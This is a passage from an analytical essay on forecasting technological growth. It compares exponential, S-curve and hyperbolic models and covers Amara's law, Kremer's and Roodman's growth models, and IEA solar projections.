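| 4 | 8 | 89% | 9 |
| 5 | 16 | 94% | 5 |

The score follows the upper half of an S-curve while the ratio grows exponentially. It would be wrong to fit an exponential curve to these scores or to conclude from them that AI was improving more slowly. To find out whether improvement is slowing, researchers need a harder test or a measure without a maximum, such as the time horizon.

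Splained has a better argument about cost. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a set of logic puzzles, the leading system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt, while the much lower-scoring GPT-5.1 cost $0.28 on a more modest setting. If much of the improvement comes from spending more per task, it will slow when the spending does, as with chip research.

### When growth bends, and at what level

Kurzweil agrees that his exponential trends will eventually become S-curves, but he expects this to happen after the singularity, too late to affect his prediction. To answer him, critics have to say when growth will slow and the level at which it will stop.

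Modis tries to estimate a trend's ceiling from its early growth. He calculates that an exponential curve runs 15 percent above the matching S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. A trend that is only now starting to fall behind an exponential therefore has a ceiling about seven times its current level. Modis adds that nothing can have a serious effect on society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, so anything that already matters can grow only about tenfold.

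His arithmetic is correct, but he supports the one-tenth rule with only a few examples and a comparison to tree seedlings. For Moore's law, he allowed at most an eightfold increase from 2012. Nvidia's largest chip of that year had 7.1 billion transistors, and each half of its 2024 Blackwell processor has nearly fifteen times as many.

Modis's population forecasts also show how much a ceiling can depend on the choice of data. The curve he fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 stays below 10 billion people until 2100. Another, fitted to the years 0 to 2000, levels off at 1.75 trillion.

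Even a large disagreement about an S-curve's ceiling may move the inflection point by only a few years. With the same early growth, a ceiling ten times higher delays the inflection point by 3.3 doubling times. Suppose two people agree that METR's time horizon follows an S-curve, but one puts the ceiling at a month of work and the other at a forty-year career. With a doubling time of 207 days, their inflection points are about five years apart.

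## Amara's law and its two errors

Kurzweil and his critics disagree about which curve technology follows. Amara's law is that people's expectations are too high relative to that curve in the short run and too low in the long run.

### Where the saying comes from

Roy Amara was an engineer and forecaster. According to Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague, he spent 18 years at the Stanford Research Institute, where he worked on ERMA, an early computer. In 1970 he became president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit that helps companies and governments think about the long term.

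It is unclear when Amara first made the remark. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates it to 1978 but names no document. Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under Amara from 1984, thought it probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Ridley quotes him in a newspaper column, *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Saffo added that Amara considered the remark obvious and disliked having his name on it. Amara's colleagues disagreed about the exact wording, according to a 2001 email from one of them that Atkins (2001) reposted in *Amara's law*. Before making the law the first of his seven errors in 2017, Brooks had credited a similar sentence to the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke in slides titled *Robotics*.

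The idea is older than 1978. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider wrote that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so he was probably repeating something he had heard. Bill Gates's version, which the quotation site WIST (2023) traces to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, compares two years with ten.

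Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, had described both errors in the 1950s. In a passage from *Techniques of Systems Analysis* reproduced on the blog Isegoria, they recall that between 1945 and 1947 many competent engineers promised wonderful electronic computers within a year or two. By 1949 only modest machines existed. Some engineers joked that they were very reliable, because whenever anyone asked, they said the computer would be ready in 18 months. By 1951 almost all of the better machines worked well, and five years later customers could buy computers that outperformed the wildest extrapolations of 1946.

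Unlike most examples of Amara's law, that story has dates. The short run was about three years and the long run about ten. But the story is about how good the machines were, whereas Licklider's maxim is about what people can get done and Amara's version is about a technology's effect.

### Why people expect too much at first

In *Amara's Law*, a June 2026 essay on Digitopoly, the economist Shane Greenstein attributes the first error to economic friction that designers overlook. A company that wants a new tool has to get it through procurement, check that it works with existing systems, train people to use it and win over those who like their old routines.

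His examples are quite mundane. VideaHealth makes software that finds cavities in X-rays. It won dentists over with its coloured overlays rather than its accuracy, because they could show the overlays to patients who might otherwise leave without a filling. In digital music, the MP3 format made songs small enough to send over the internet, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them. But the industry had no suitable licences or payment systems, so digital music took years to become a viable business after the technology worked.

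Kahn and Mann had a less charitable explanation. They thought many estimates of how well new equipment would perform were goals, and often idealized ones. In another passage on Isegoria, they compare these estimates to the figure a porter gives when a traveller asks what his average tip is. The porter says "$2.00", and when the traveller pays it, he replies that this is the first time anybody has come up to his average.

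It matters which explanation is right. If designers overlook friction, they can make better forecasts by watching customers at work. But if they are quoting a goal, perhaps to win a contract, they may already know that the forecast is too high.

### Why they expect too little later

Friction alone can't explain the second error. If a technology had exactly the effect people predicted, but five years late, their forecasts would be too high at first and then correct, but never too low.

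Greenstein attributes the underestimate to accumulated changes that nobody could have foreseen together. After Napster, with revenues falling and record companies in court, people could reasonably have concluded that digital music was overrated. The iPod and iTunes came next, followed by smartphones, subscriptions and streaming. Each made the others more useful, and together they changed how people make, find and pay for music. The commercial internet developed in a similar way after 1995, as hundreds of thousands of firms and users tried things out and copied what worked.

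Sometimes the missing piece comes from a different field. Kahn and Mann write that work on intercontinental missiles lagged because the missiles could not be guided accurately enough. Then the hydrogen bomb made even an inaccurate missile useful. The engine came from another programme that had developed a rocket booster for a cruise missile.

Brooks's example, quoted by the blog New Savanna (2022), is the Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States launched the first satellite in 1978. A receiver that picks up signals from four satellites can calculate its latitude, longitude and height, and the armed forces wanted the system mainly to deliver weapons precisely. The programme was nearly cancelled several times in the 1980s. American forces first relied on it in a major war in 1991, and the full system was not operational until 1995. Today people use GPS to find a restaurant or measure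 a run, and electricity grids use its clocks to stay synchronized.

GPS is a good example of the second error but a poor one of the first, because the officials who nearly cancelled it did not expect too much of it in the short run.

Greenstein's account of accumulation also explains only why some technologies exceed expectations, not why people would underestimate technology in general. If later changes are impossible to foresee, some of them should make a technology matter less than people expected. GPS did this to LORAN, an older system of radio beacons for ships and aircraft, which the United States switched off in 2010.

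### A straight-line forecast and three curves

Saffo gave a simpler explanation in a talk summarized in Long Now's *Rules of Forecasting* (2008). He said that people expect linear change but new technologies follow S-curves, so people routinely make both errors.

Invented numbers show when this is true. Suppose forecasters expect a technology's effect, in whatever unit, to grow by 10 a year from zero. The true value starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. With no ceiling it is 2^t after t years, and with a ceiling of K it follows a logistic curve:

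y = K·2^t / (K − 1 + 2^t)

| Year | Forecast | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 50 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 80 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 15 | 150 | 32,768 | 970 | 99.7 |

With no ceiling, the forecast is almost four times the true value in year 3 and less than a third of it in year 8. A ceiling of 1,000 makes little difference. In both cases the true value overtakes the forecast at about year 6. Amara's law therefore fits an exponential and an S-curve with a high ceiling equally well, so people who have seen both errors still can't tell which curve the technology is on.

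With a ceiling of 100, the true value never overtakes the forecast. It comes closest around year 9, when it is 84 and the forecast is 90, and then flattens while the forecast keeps rising. People therefore overestimate this technology in both the short run and the long run. With these numbers, the second half of Amara's law holds only if the ceiling is at least about 109.

The higher the early forecasts, the higher the ceiling must be for the technology to overtake them. If forecasters had expected 100 a year instead of 10, an exponential would still have overtaken them just before year 10, but the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 never would have. A technology can therefore become a hundred or even a thousand times more important than it was at the start and still disappoint its early forecasters.

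If growth has any ceiling, the underestimate also ends once the forecaster extends the straight line far enough. With a ceiling of 1,000, the line catches up with the curve again in year 100 and is too high from then on.

Saffo's explanation leaves out why the forecasters expected 10 a year. The true value rises by only 1 in the first year. Someone who extended that gain would forecast 4 for year 3, when the true value is 8 with no ceiling, and 9 for year 8, when it is 256. Those forecasts are too low throughout, so exponential growth bias can produce the second error but not the first. To make both errors, people have to start with a line much steeper than the early results justify, because of excitement, salesmanship or overlooked friction.

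### How long is the long run?

Amara gave no timescale. Ridley suggests that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little in its first twenty, so they get it about right at fifteen.

In the table, the forecast matches the true value at about year 6. For them to match at year 15, the true value would have to double every two and a half years and forecasters would have to expect a gain of about 4 a year. Another technology could easily have a different doubling time or more optimistic forecasts, so there is no reason to expect the match to come in the same year for every technology.

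Ridley's examples don't fit his fifteen-year figure very well. His first is William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, which imagined a world of linked computers. He writes that this vision looked a bit overrated fifteen years later, when the dotcom bubble burst. By his rule, people should have been about right by then. He also writes that inventors had perfected light bulbs, dynamos and electric motors by 1885, but that electricity did not begin to transform factories until the early decades of the twentieth century.

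Another of Ridley's examples shows that "short run" is ambiguous about when the period starts. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. Ridley treats this as the second error, made by someone writing after the early excitement. But Krugman was looking only seven years ahead, and his forecast was too low. This counts against Amara's law if the short run starts when someone makes a forecast, but supports it if the short run starts when the technology appears.

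Saffo seems to have meant the second reading. *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting* (McGee's Musings, 2005) reports that he linked each error to a stage of the S-curve, saying that people overestimate the speed of change early on and underestimate it later.

On this reading, the law is much easier to satisfy. Take the technology with a ceiling of 100, and suppose a disappointed forecaster in year 3 drops the original line and instead projects the latest yearly gain of 3.6 forward. The new forecast for year 8 is about 25, but the true value is 72. People have made both errors, even though the technology never reaches the original forecast.

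The starting date is just as flexible. Brooks first saw a talk about a car that drove itself on a German motorway in 1987, and first rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012. Counting fifteen years from the talk gives 2002, when hardly anyone outside research was thinking about such cars, while counting from the ride gives 2027. In August 2026, Brooks said that Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, could operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny number compared with all the cars in the city. Ridley expected widespread disappointment about self-driving cars ten years after his column, and large numbers of the cars themselves ten years after that.

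### Technologies that never came back

People usually illustrate Amara's law with the internet, GPS or electricity, which they still talk about because these technologies became important. Brooks also names technologies that did not become important, or have not so far. Every company that set out to build the Hyperloop, a scheme to send passengers through low-pressure tubes, has shut down. He describes blockchain and the metaverse, two other heavily promoted technologies, as pretty much gone.

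A defender of Amara's law can always answer that the long run hasn't arrived yet, or change what counts as the technology. In the 1980s, companies hoped that expert systems, programs built from the rules that specialists follow, would let them lay off their experts. This was wrong as a forecast about expert systems, in both the short run and the long run, but as a forecast about AI it may only have been early. Brooks writes that two old predictions he had cited as having aged badly have aged well after another 37 years, and he counts them as instances of Amara's law.

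The usual anecdotes can't show how often the second error happens. A fair test would need a list of technologies made before anyone knew which would succeed, with dated forecasts for each. Some researchers have scored old forecasts in roughly this way.

Bob Seidensticker's *Future Hype*, a sceptical book about technological change, offers an alternative to Amara's law, which is that people overestimate new inventions and underestimate the ones they grew up with. He invites readers to live in the woods for a week and see whether the laptop is what they miss most. His formula fits electricity and GPS as well as Amara's law does, but it gives no reason to think that the latest invention will ever become as important.

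Brooks thinks the law should make optimists a little more pessimistic and pessimists a little more optimistic, at least for a while. In practice, people can use whichever half of the law suits them. Sceptics can dismiss current excitement about AI as the first error, while enthusiasts can dismiss poor results so far as the usual short-run disappointment. Consultants also find the law useful. In *When Amara's Law meets horizon X*, a blog post for the consultancy PwC, Likens and Goldhammer (2026) write that it held for almost half a century.

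Amara's law gives no dates, so it is hard to prove either side wrong. By Ridley's rule, expectations should be about right after fifteen years. That would be 2027 if the count starts with the neural-network breakthrough of 2012, or 2037 if it starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

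## The case that long-run growth has been faster than exponential

In Saffo's account of Amara's law, forecasters draw a straight line where they should draw a curve. Over thousands of years, even a forecast of steady exponential growth would have been too low. World population grew by about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, according to the estimates in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Extending that rate from the year 1 gives a forecast of about 350 million people for 1960. The actual population that year was 3 billion and was growing by 2 percent a year.

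### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explains this acceleration with a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The loop depends on the fact that any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, even though they can't all use the same plough. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and the whole population can use them all.

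In the model, p is population, A is the level of technology and Y is output. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds a little less than the one before, and the exponent α is below 1:

Y = A·p^α, so income per person = A / p^(1−α)

Kremer then borrows an assumption from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until it has eaten up any gain in living standards. Income per person therefore always returns to the same subsistence level, and population can rise only when technology does:

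growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

If 1 − α is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, technology that is 1 percent better supports 3 percent more people. Finally, each person contributes g to the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = g·p

Putting the last two equations together gives

growth rate of p = c·p, where c = g / (1 − α)

When population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. This is hyperbolic growth, p = 1 / (c(T − t)), where p is population, t is time, c is a constant and T is the date at which the formula gives an infinite population.

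The Malthusian step has good support. Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared preindustrial countries in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* and found that better technology and land had made populations denser but not noticeably richer.

The step from people to ideas is easier to doubt, since Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling in one field after another. Kremer considers a case where ideas get harder to find, with each invention adding a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Doubling the population then raises the population's growth rate by about 59 percent, compared with 100 percent in the basic model, so growth is slower but still superexponential.

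### Kremer's two tests

Kremer compared the size of the population with its growth rate over 37 periods between 1,000,000 BC and 1990, and found that each additional billion people went with about half a percentage point more growth a year. If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of population, the two would have been unrelated. Taken literally, the relationship implies that population would grow from 5.33 billion in 1990 to infinity by around 2026. Kremer did not forecast this, because he expected population growth to slow.

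The model also implies that isolated regions with more people should have invented more. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. Kremer assumed that larger regions had started with more people, then compared how far each had developed by about 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 |
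|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | less than 0.01 | 0 |

He ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmanians lacked. Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

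But five regions is a very small sample, and they differed in more than size. For example, the Old World had horses and oxen to pull ploughs and carts, and the Americas did not. The model also fits the numbers only loosely. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needed a value of c about six times the one from his population data, and even then the model predicted only a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas.

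### The doomsday equation

Three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois had published nearly the same equation in 1960, without the economics. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, thought the logistic curve suited fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for food, so that each does worse as their number grows. People can communicate and join forces against nature, and a larger population may be better at it. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population instead of falling. Fitting this to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, they got

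N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population doubles roughly whenever the time left halves. The date 2026.87 is Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years.

Kremer presumes that they announced the date in jest, but they made a serious case for the fit. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

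The table sets the formula beside the actual population, in billions, with the yearly growth rate that the formula implies.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

The formula predicted population well for a generation. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so population should have doubled by about 1994. The mathematician Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was ahead of that schedule in 1994.

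The formula then began to predict impossible growth. Its figure for 2020 was 14.4 percent, which would have required every woman of childbearing age to have a baby about every 20 months, even if nobody died. Popular articles such as Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* gave the date some attention in 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive when it passed.

### How falling fertility broke the loop

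*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. Total population stayed above the formula's prediction for about 25 years after that peak, so the total alone would not have revealed the slowdown.

Kremer explained this with a fuller version of his model, in which population takes time to respond to better technology. While technology improves slowly, people multiply fast enough to use up the gains. But the loop keeps speeding up technology, and people can multiply only so fast. Eventually output grows faster than population, and people get richer. Above a certain income they have fewer children, because their time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child. Demographers call the shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives the demographic transition.

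Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a similar drop through a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just over two children. Some governments, above all China's, pressured people to have smaller families, but fertility also fell in most countries that did not.

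People kept having ideas, and the ideas kept raising output, but higher output no longer led to more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls this the cancellation of the singularity and suggests that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Without such a replacement for population growth, technological progress in Kremer's model fades when population stops growing if ideas get harder to find, because the growth rate of technology ends up proportional to the growth rate of population.

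### Hanson's growth modes

World output kept growing quickly after population growth slowed, so later researchers turned to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Holden Karnofsky observes in *A note on historical economic growth* that the rapid growth of gross world product over the past two centuries could come from continuous acceleration or from a jump to a new mode of growth.

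In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, models the jumps by describing two million years of output as a combination of exponential modes, each growing at its own steady rate. A fast mode starts out so small that it hardly affects the total until it catches up with the slower one.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest contributor from |
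|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

This version, which Hanson prefers, missed the data by 1.7 percent on average. The best hyperbola missed by 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the modes, because each one adds parameters that he could adjust to fit the data.

Farming and industry each grew over a hundred times faster than the growth mode before it. If another mode follows with a similar jump, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's estimates of when it might start range from 1976 to 2120, and two of the dates, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he revised the paper.

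Hanson acknowledged that the economy might be close to limits that rule out any faster mode, and he considered his dates less reliable than his growth rates. When he fitted the preferred model to data that stopped in 1900, it gave 22-fold growth over the following century, but actual growth was 37-fold. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time that he now measured in days.

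The years since then count against the preferred model. It predicted that farming and industry would contribute equally in 2020, putting the economy's growth rate halfway between theirs, a rate that doubles output in about 12.5 years. By Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

### Roodman's random shocks

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled continuous acceleration instead. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assumes that

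growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + a random shock

where y is gross world product, s sets the pace and δ allows for steady losses such as wear and tear. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and output can reach infinity at a finite date. Kremer's basic model corresponds to a B of 1. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55. Leaving losses and shocks aside, each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by about 46 percent.

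The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and their effects carry forward. Roodman ran the model repeatedly from 10,000 BC to produce alternative histories. In one, the economy exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000.

Starting from actual output in 2019, Roodman's model gives 2047 as the median year in which output becomes infinite, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. If the model is right, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. But Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could soar or crash. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output shot up and then fell to almost nothing.

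This instability remains even if research gets harder. In a related model, Roodman uses a number that is zero if a given investment in research always produces the same amount of new technology, and negative if it produces less as technology advances. The economy is unstable as long as this number is above about −9, and he calculates a value of about −3 from Bloom and colleagues' figures for the United States. But this model also assumes that higher output leads to more people, a link that falling fertility broke.

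Roodman's main model fits recent decades badly. Every data point since 1990 has been unusually low by the model's standards, whereas world output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations based on earlier data. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 also moved the year in which the model projects infinite output from 2031 to 2047, so that year was almost as far away in 2019 as it had been in 2000.

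In older data, too, the date at which extrapolated growth reaches infinity depends on the period used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that extrapolating from growth between the years 0 and 500 gives a date somewhere between 1700 and 2000, while extrapolating from the next five centuries gives about 2100.

Roodman's fitted curve for world output also passes $500 trillion in 2037. Actual output was $74 trillion in 2019 and has since grown by about 3 percent a year. To reach $500 trillion by 2037, it would now have to grow by about 17 percent a year.

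### Bad data and a single break

In his 2020 essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, questioned whether the historical record supports any of these curves. The essay started a long debate, in which Roodman took part.

The data are poor. Kremer, Roodman and Hanson all take most of their early population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their numbers, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." A 2023 review by What We Owe the Future, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, found that the best-known series on past incomes, by Angus Maddison, relies heavily on the same atlas for the period before 1500.

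Early output is even more uncertain. In *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present* (1998), the source of Hanson's figures, DeLong estimated some early incomes from population growth. Roodman filled gaps in his series by assuming that income had risen in step with population. DeLong's and Roodman's output figures are therefore not an independent check on Kremer's. Hanson later called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*.

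Kremer replies that random errors would tend to hide his pattern rather than create it. If historians undercount the population in one century, it looks too small and its growth into the next century looks too fast, which is the opposite of what he found. When Roodman multiplied or divided the oldest figures by 2.7, and adjusted later ones by less, the date at which his model reaches infinity moved only to 2043 or 2050.

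Neither reply settles whether growth sped up gradually or in one jump. Garfinkel argues that Kremer's main result shows only that population growth has increased, which everyone already knew. Slow growth for thousands of years, followed by a single jump at the industrial revolution, would also produce a strong link between population and growth.

Kremer's own table partly supports this objection. Population grew by about 0.12 percent a year between 1000 BC and the year 1, but by only 0.06 percent a year between the year 1 and 1500, when there were many more people to have ideas. He points to disasters such as the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and finds that the link between population size and growth holds over long periods even before industrialization. That may be right, but a theory of steady acceleration should fit a period of fifteen centuries better than this.

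Garfinkel leans towards a messier history, in which growth within each era followed no neat curve but stayed below some rough maximum. Roodman objected that nobody can test this alternative until someone states it as a statistical model. He also said that Garfinkel had mostly argued against a B of exactly 1, even though any B above 0 leads to infinity. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all those episodes are in the past.

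Roodman added that a history of jumps doesn't rule out another one. He argued that Hanson's approach would also predict a singularity if each new mode soon gave way to a still faster one. But two jumps are very little evidence for whether or when a third will come.

### Two centuries of steady growth

The richest economies are the hardest to reconcile with continuous acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration, although the economy is now much larger. Poorer countries have grown faster by adopting technology that already existed, which they can't do forever.

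Roodman answers that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be steady. Standard models produce steady growth because their builders assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same pace. Without an explanation for steady growth, nobody can be sure that growth will stay steady.

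Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* similarly argues that because we don't understand why growth rose over the long run or why it has been roughly constant since 1900, we should give some probability to another rise. This is a good reason not to treat 2 percent growth as fixed, but it doesn't justify expecting explosive growth by 2047. Two hundred years of steady growth are better evidence about the next twenty years than a curve fitted to data going back to the Bronze Age.

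### What population history means for S-curves

Modis's claim that there are only S-curves fits this history badly. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start, but world population grew at a far higher percentage rate in 1960 than in any earlier century. Someone who predicted in 1700 that growth was about to level off would have been wrong for more than 250 years.

Yet population growth did slow, and no shortage of food or space forced it to. The doomsday formula contained only the date and the number of people, so it left out the income, schooling and wages that changed how many children people wanted. A superexponential trend in AI would depend on its own feedback loop, and even a close fit to past data can't show whether every step in that loop will keep working.

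The break in population growth also made plain exponential forecasts too high. Someone in 1960 who rejected the doomsday formula as absurd and instead extended that year's 2 percent growth would have forecast about 11 billion people for 2026, nearly 3 billion too many. An S-curve would have had the right shape, but the growth rate was still rising in 1960, so no one could have estimated the ceiling from the population figures.

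## Whether early data can show where a curve will bend

An S-curve far below its ceiling is almost exactly exponential, so the ceiling of any young trend is as hard to estimate as the ceiling of world population was in 1960.

### Why the curves look alike at first

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The first three columns of figures show its path with a ceiling of 100, a ceiling of 10,000 and no ceiling. The last column shows a slightly different exponential, which starts at 1.1 and grows by 84 percent a year.

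| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling | 84% a year from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 16 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 | 64 | 43 |
| 8 | 72 | 250 | 256 | 145 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 | 489 |

At year 4, a ceiling of 10,000 makes no visible difference, and even a ceiling of 100 lowers the value by only 13 percent. An S-curve falls below its exponential by a percentage roughly equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so the gap is tiny early on. By year 10, the value is 91 with the ceiling of 100, 929 with the ceiling of 10,000 and 1,024 with no ceiling.

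In practice, forecasters don't know the exact starting value or growth rate either. The exponential in the last column stays within 10 percent of the curve with a ceiling of 100 up to year 6, when that curve has reached 39 percent of its ceiling. Someone whose measurements are off by 10 percent could reasonably choose the exponential, and would then forecast nearly 500 for year 10 instead of 91.

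*Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020) draws the same conclusion for epidemics. A forecaster can estimate the final number of infections only once the data visibly depart from exponential growth, and by then many people are already ill.

### How uncertain a fitted ceiling is

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports a simulation study Modis did with Alain Debecker. They generated data from logistic curves, added random errors and fitted about 35,000 S-curves to the noisy data. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling is within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence.

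A quantity that has reached half its ceiling can double only once more, and forecasters usually want to know the ceiling much earlier.

The study also produced tables for other cases. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, used them to put error margins on three ceilings:

| What he fitted | Share of the curve covered | Margin on the ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from traditional wells, cumulative | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |
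| World energy use per year | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| US oil from fracking, cumulative | 30% | ±30% | 95% |

The margins, including the one of 30 percent after less than a third of the curve, come from simulated data that followed true logistic curves, so they leave out the risk that a real process follows some other curve. The share of the curve covered also depends on the fit, because the data cover 30 percent of the curve only if the fitted ceiling is right.

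Using data that ended in spring 2018, Modis expected that fracking output would peak around February 2021 and that total American oil production would fall to 2.9 billion barrels in 2025. Actual production that year was about 5 billion barrels, a record.

American oil production closely followed a logistic life cycle until about 2008, when the cycle was 80 percent complete. Fracking then made production rise again. Even a well-measured ceiling may therefore apply only to the technology in use when it was measured.

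Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis, who had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves by then, warns that any fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the data allow. To compensate, he weights the data in several ways and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low after ten years, which he attributed to bad luck because the error was within the expected margin. In his entry for *Forecasting* (2020), a survey by 80 researchers and practitioners, he mentions that some people do not trust any estimate of a ceiling made before the curve's midpoint.

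More recent simulations give those sceptics some support. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) simulated an epidemic with a final size of 20,000 cases, 500 times for each setting, and tried to recover that size, the ceiling of the curve, from the first part of the data. The final size was the hardest of the three unknowns to estimate until the data extended past the peak in new cases, which is the inflection point of the total. With noisier data, uncertainty about the final size sometimes grew as the epidemic began to slow, then dropped sharply after the peak.

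### Plateaus called too early

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how, in the Outlook's main scenario, the IEA raised its starting point for solar power each year to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay at about that level. On an S-curve of total capacity, annual additions stop growing at the inflection point, so the IEA was in effect placing the inflection point in the present each year.

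ScienceAlert reports that in early 2016 the IEA projected the world would add 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, with growth levelling off from 2017. The world added about 100 gigawatts in 2017. Evans (2021) reports in *‘Exceptional new normal’* that by May 2021 the IEA was raising its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25 percent after only six months.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer examined every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022. They wrote in pv magazine that the IEA projected total energy demand fairly well but largely underestimated solar. Even in the IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, annual solar installations peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040, but the world already installed 593 gigawatts in 2024.

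Companies that sell forecasts made similar mistakes. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* notes that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual solar installations to reach at most 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, about a fifth of what the world installed in 2024.

In the IEA's defence, its main scenario showed what would happen under policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and governments kept adding more. That is a reason not to use the scenario as a forecast, though many people did. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer think installations may reach 3,000 gigawatts a year during the 2030s, which could turn out to be too high.

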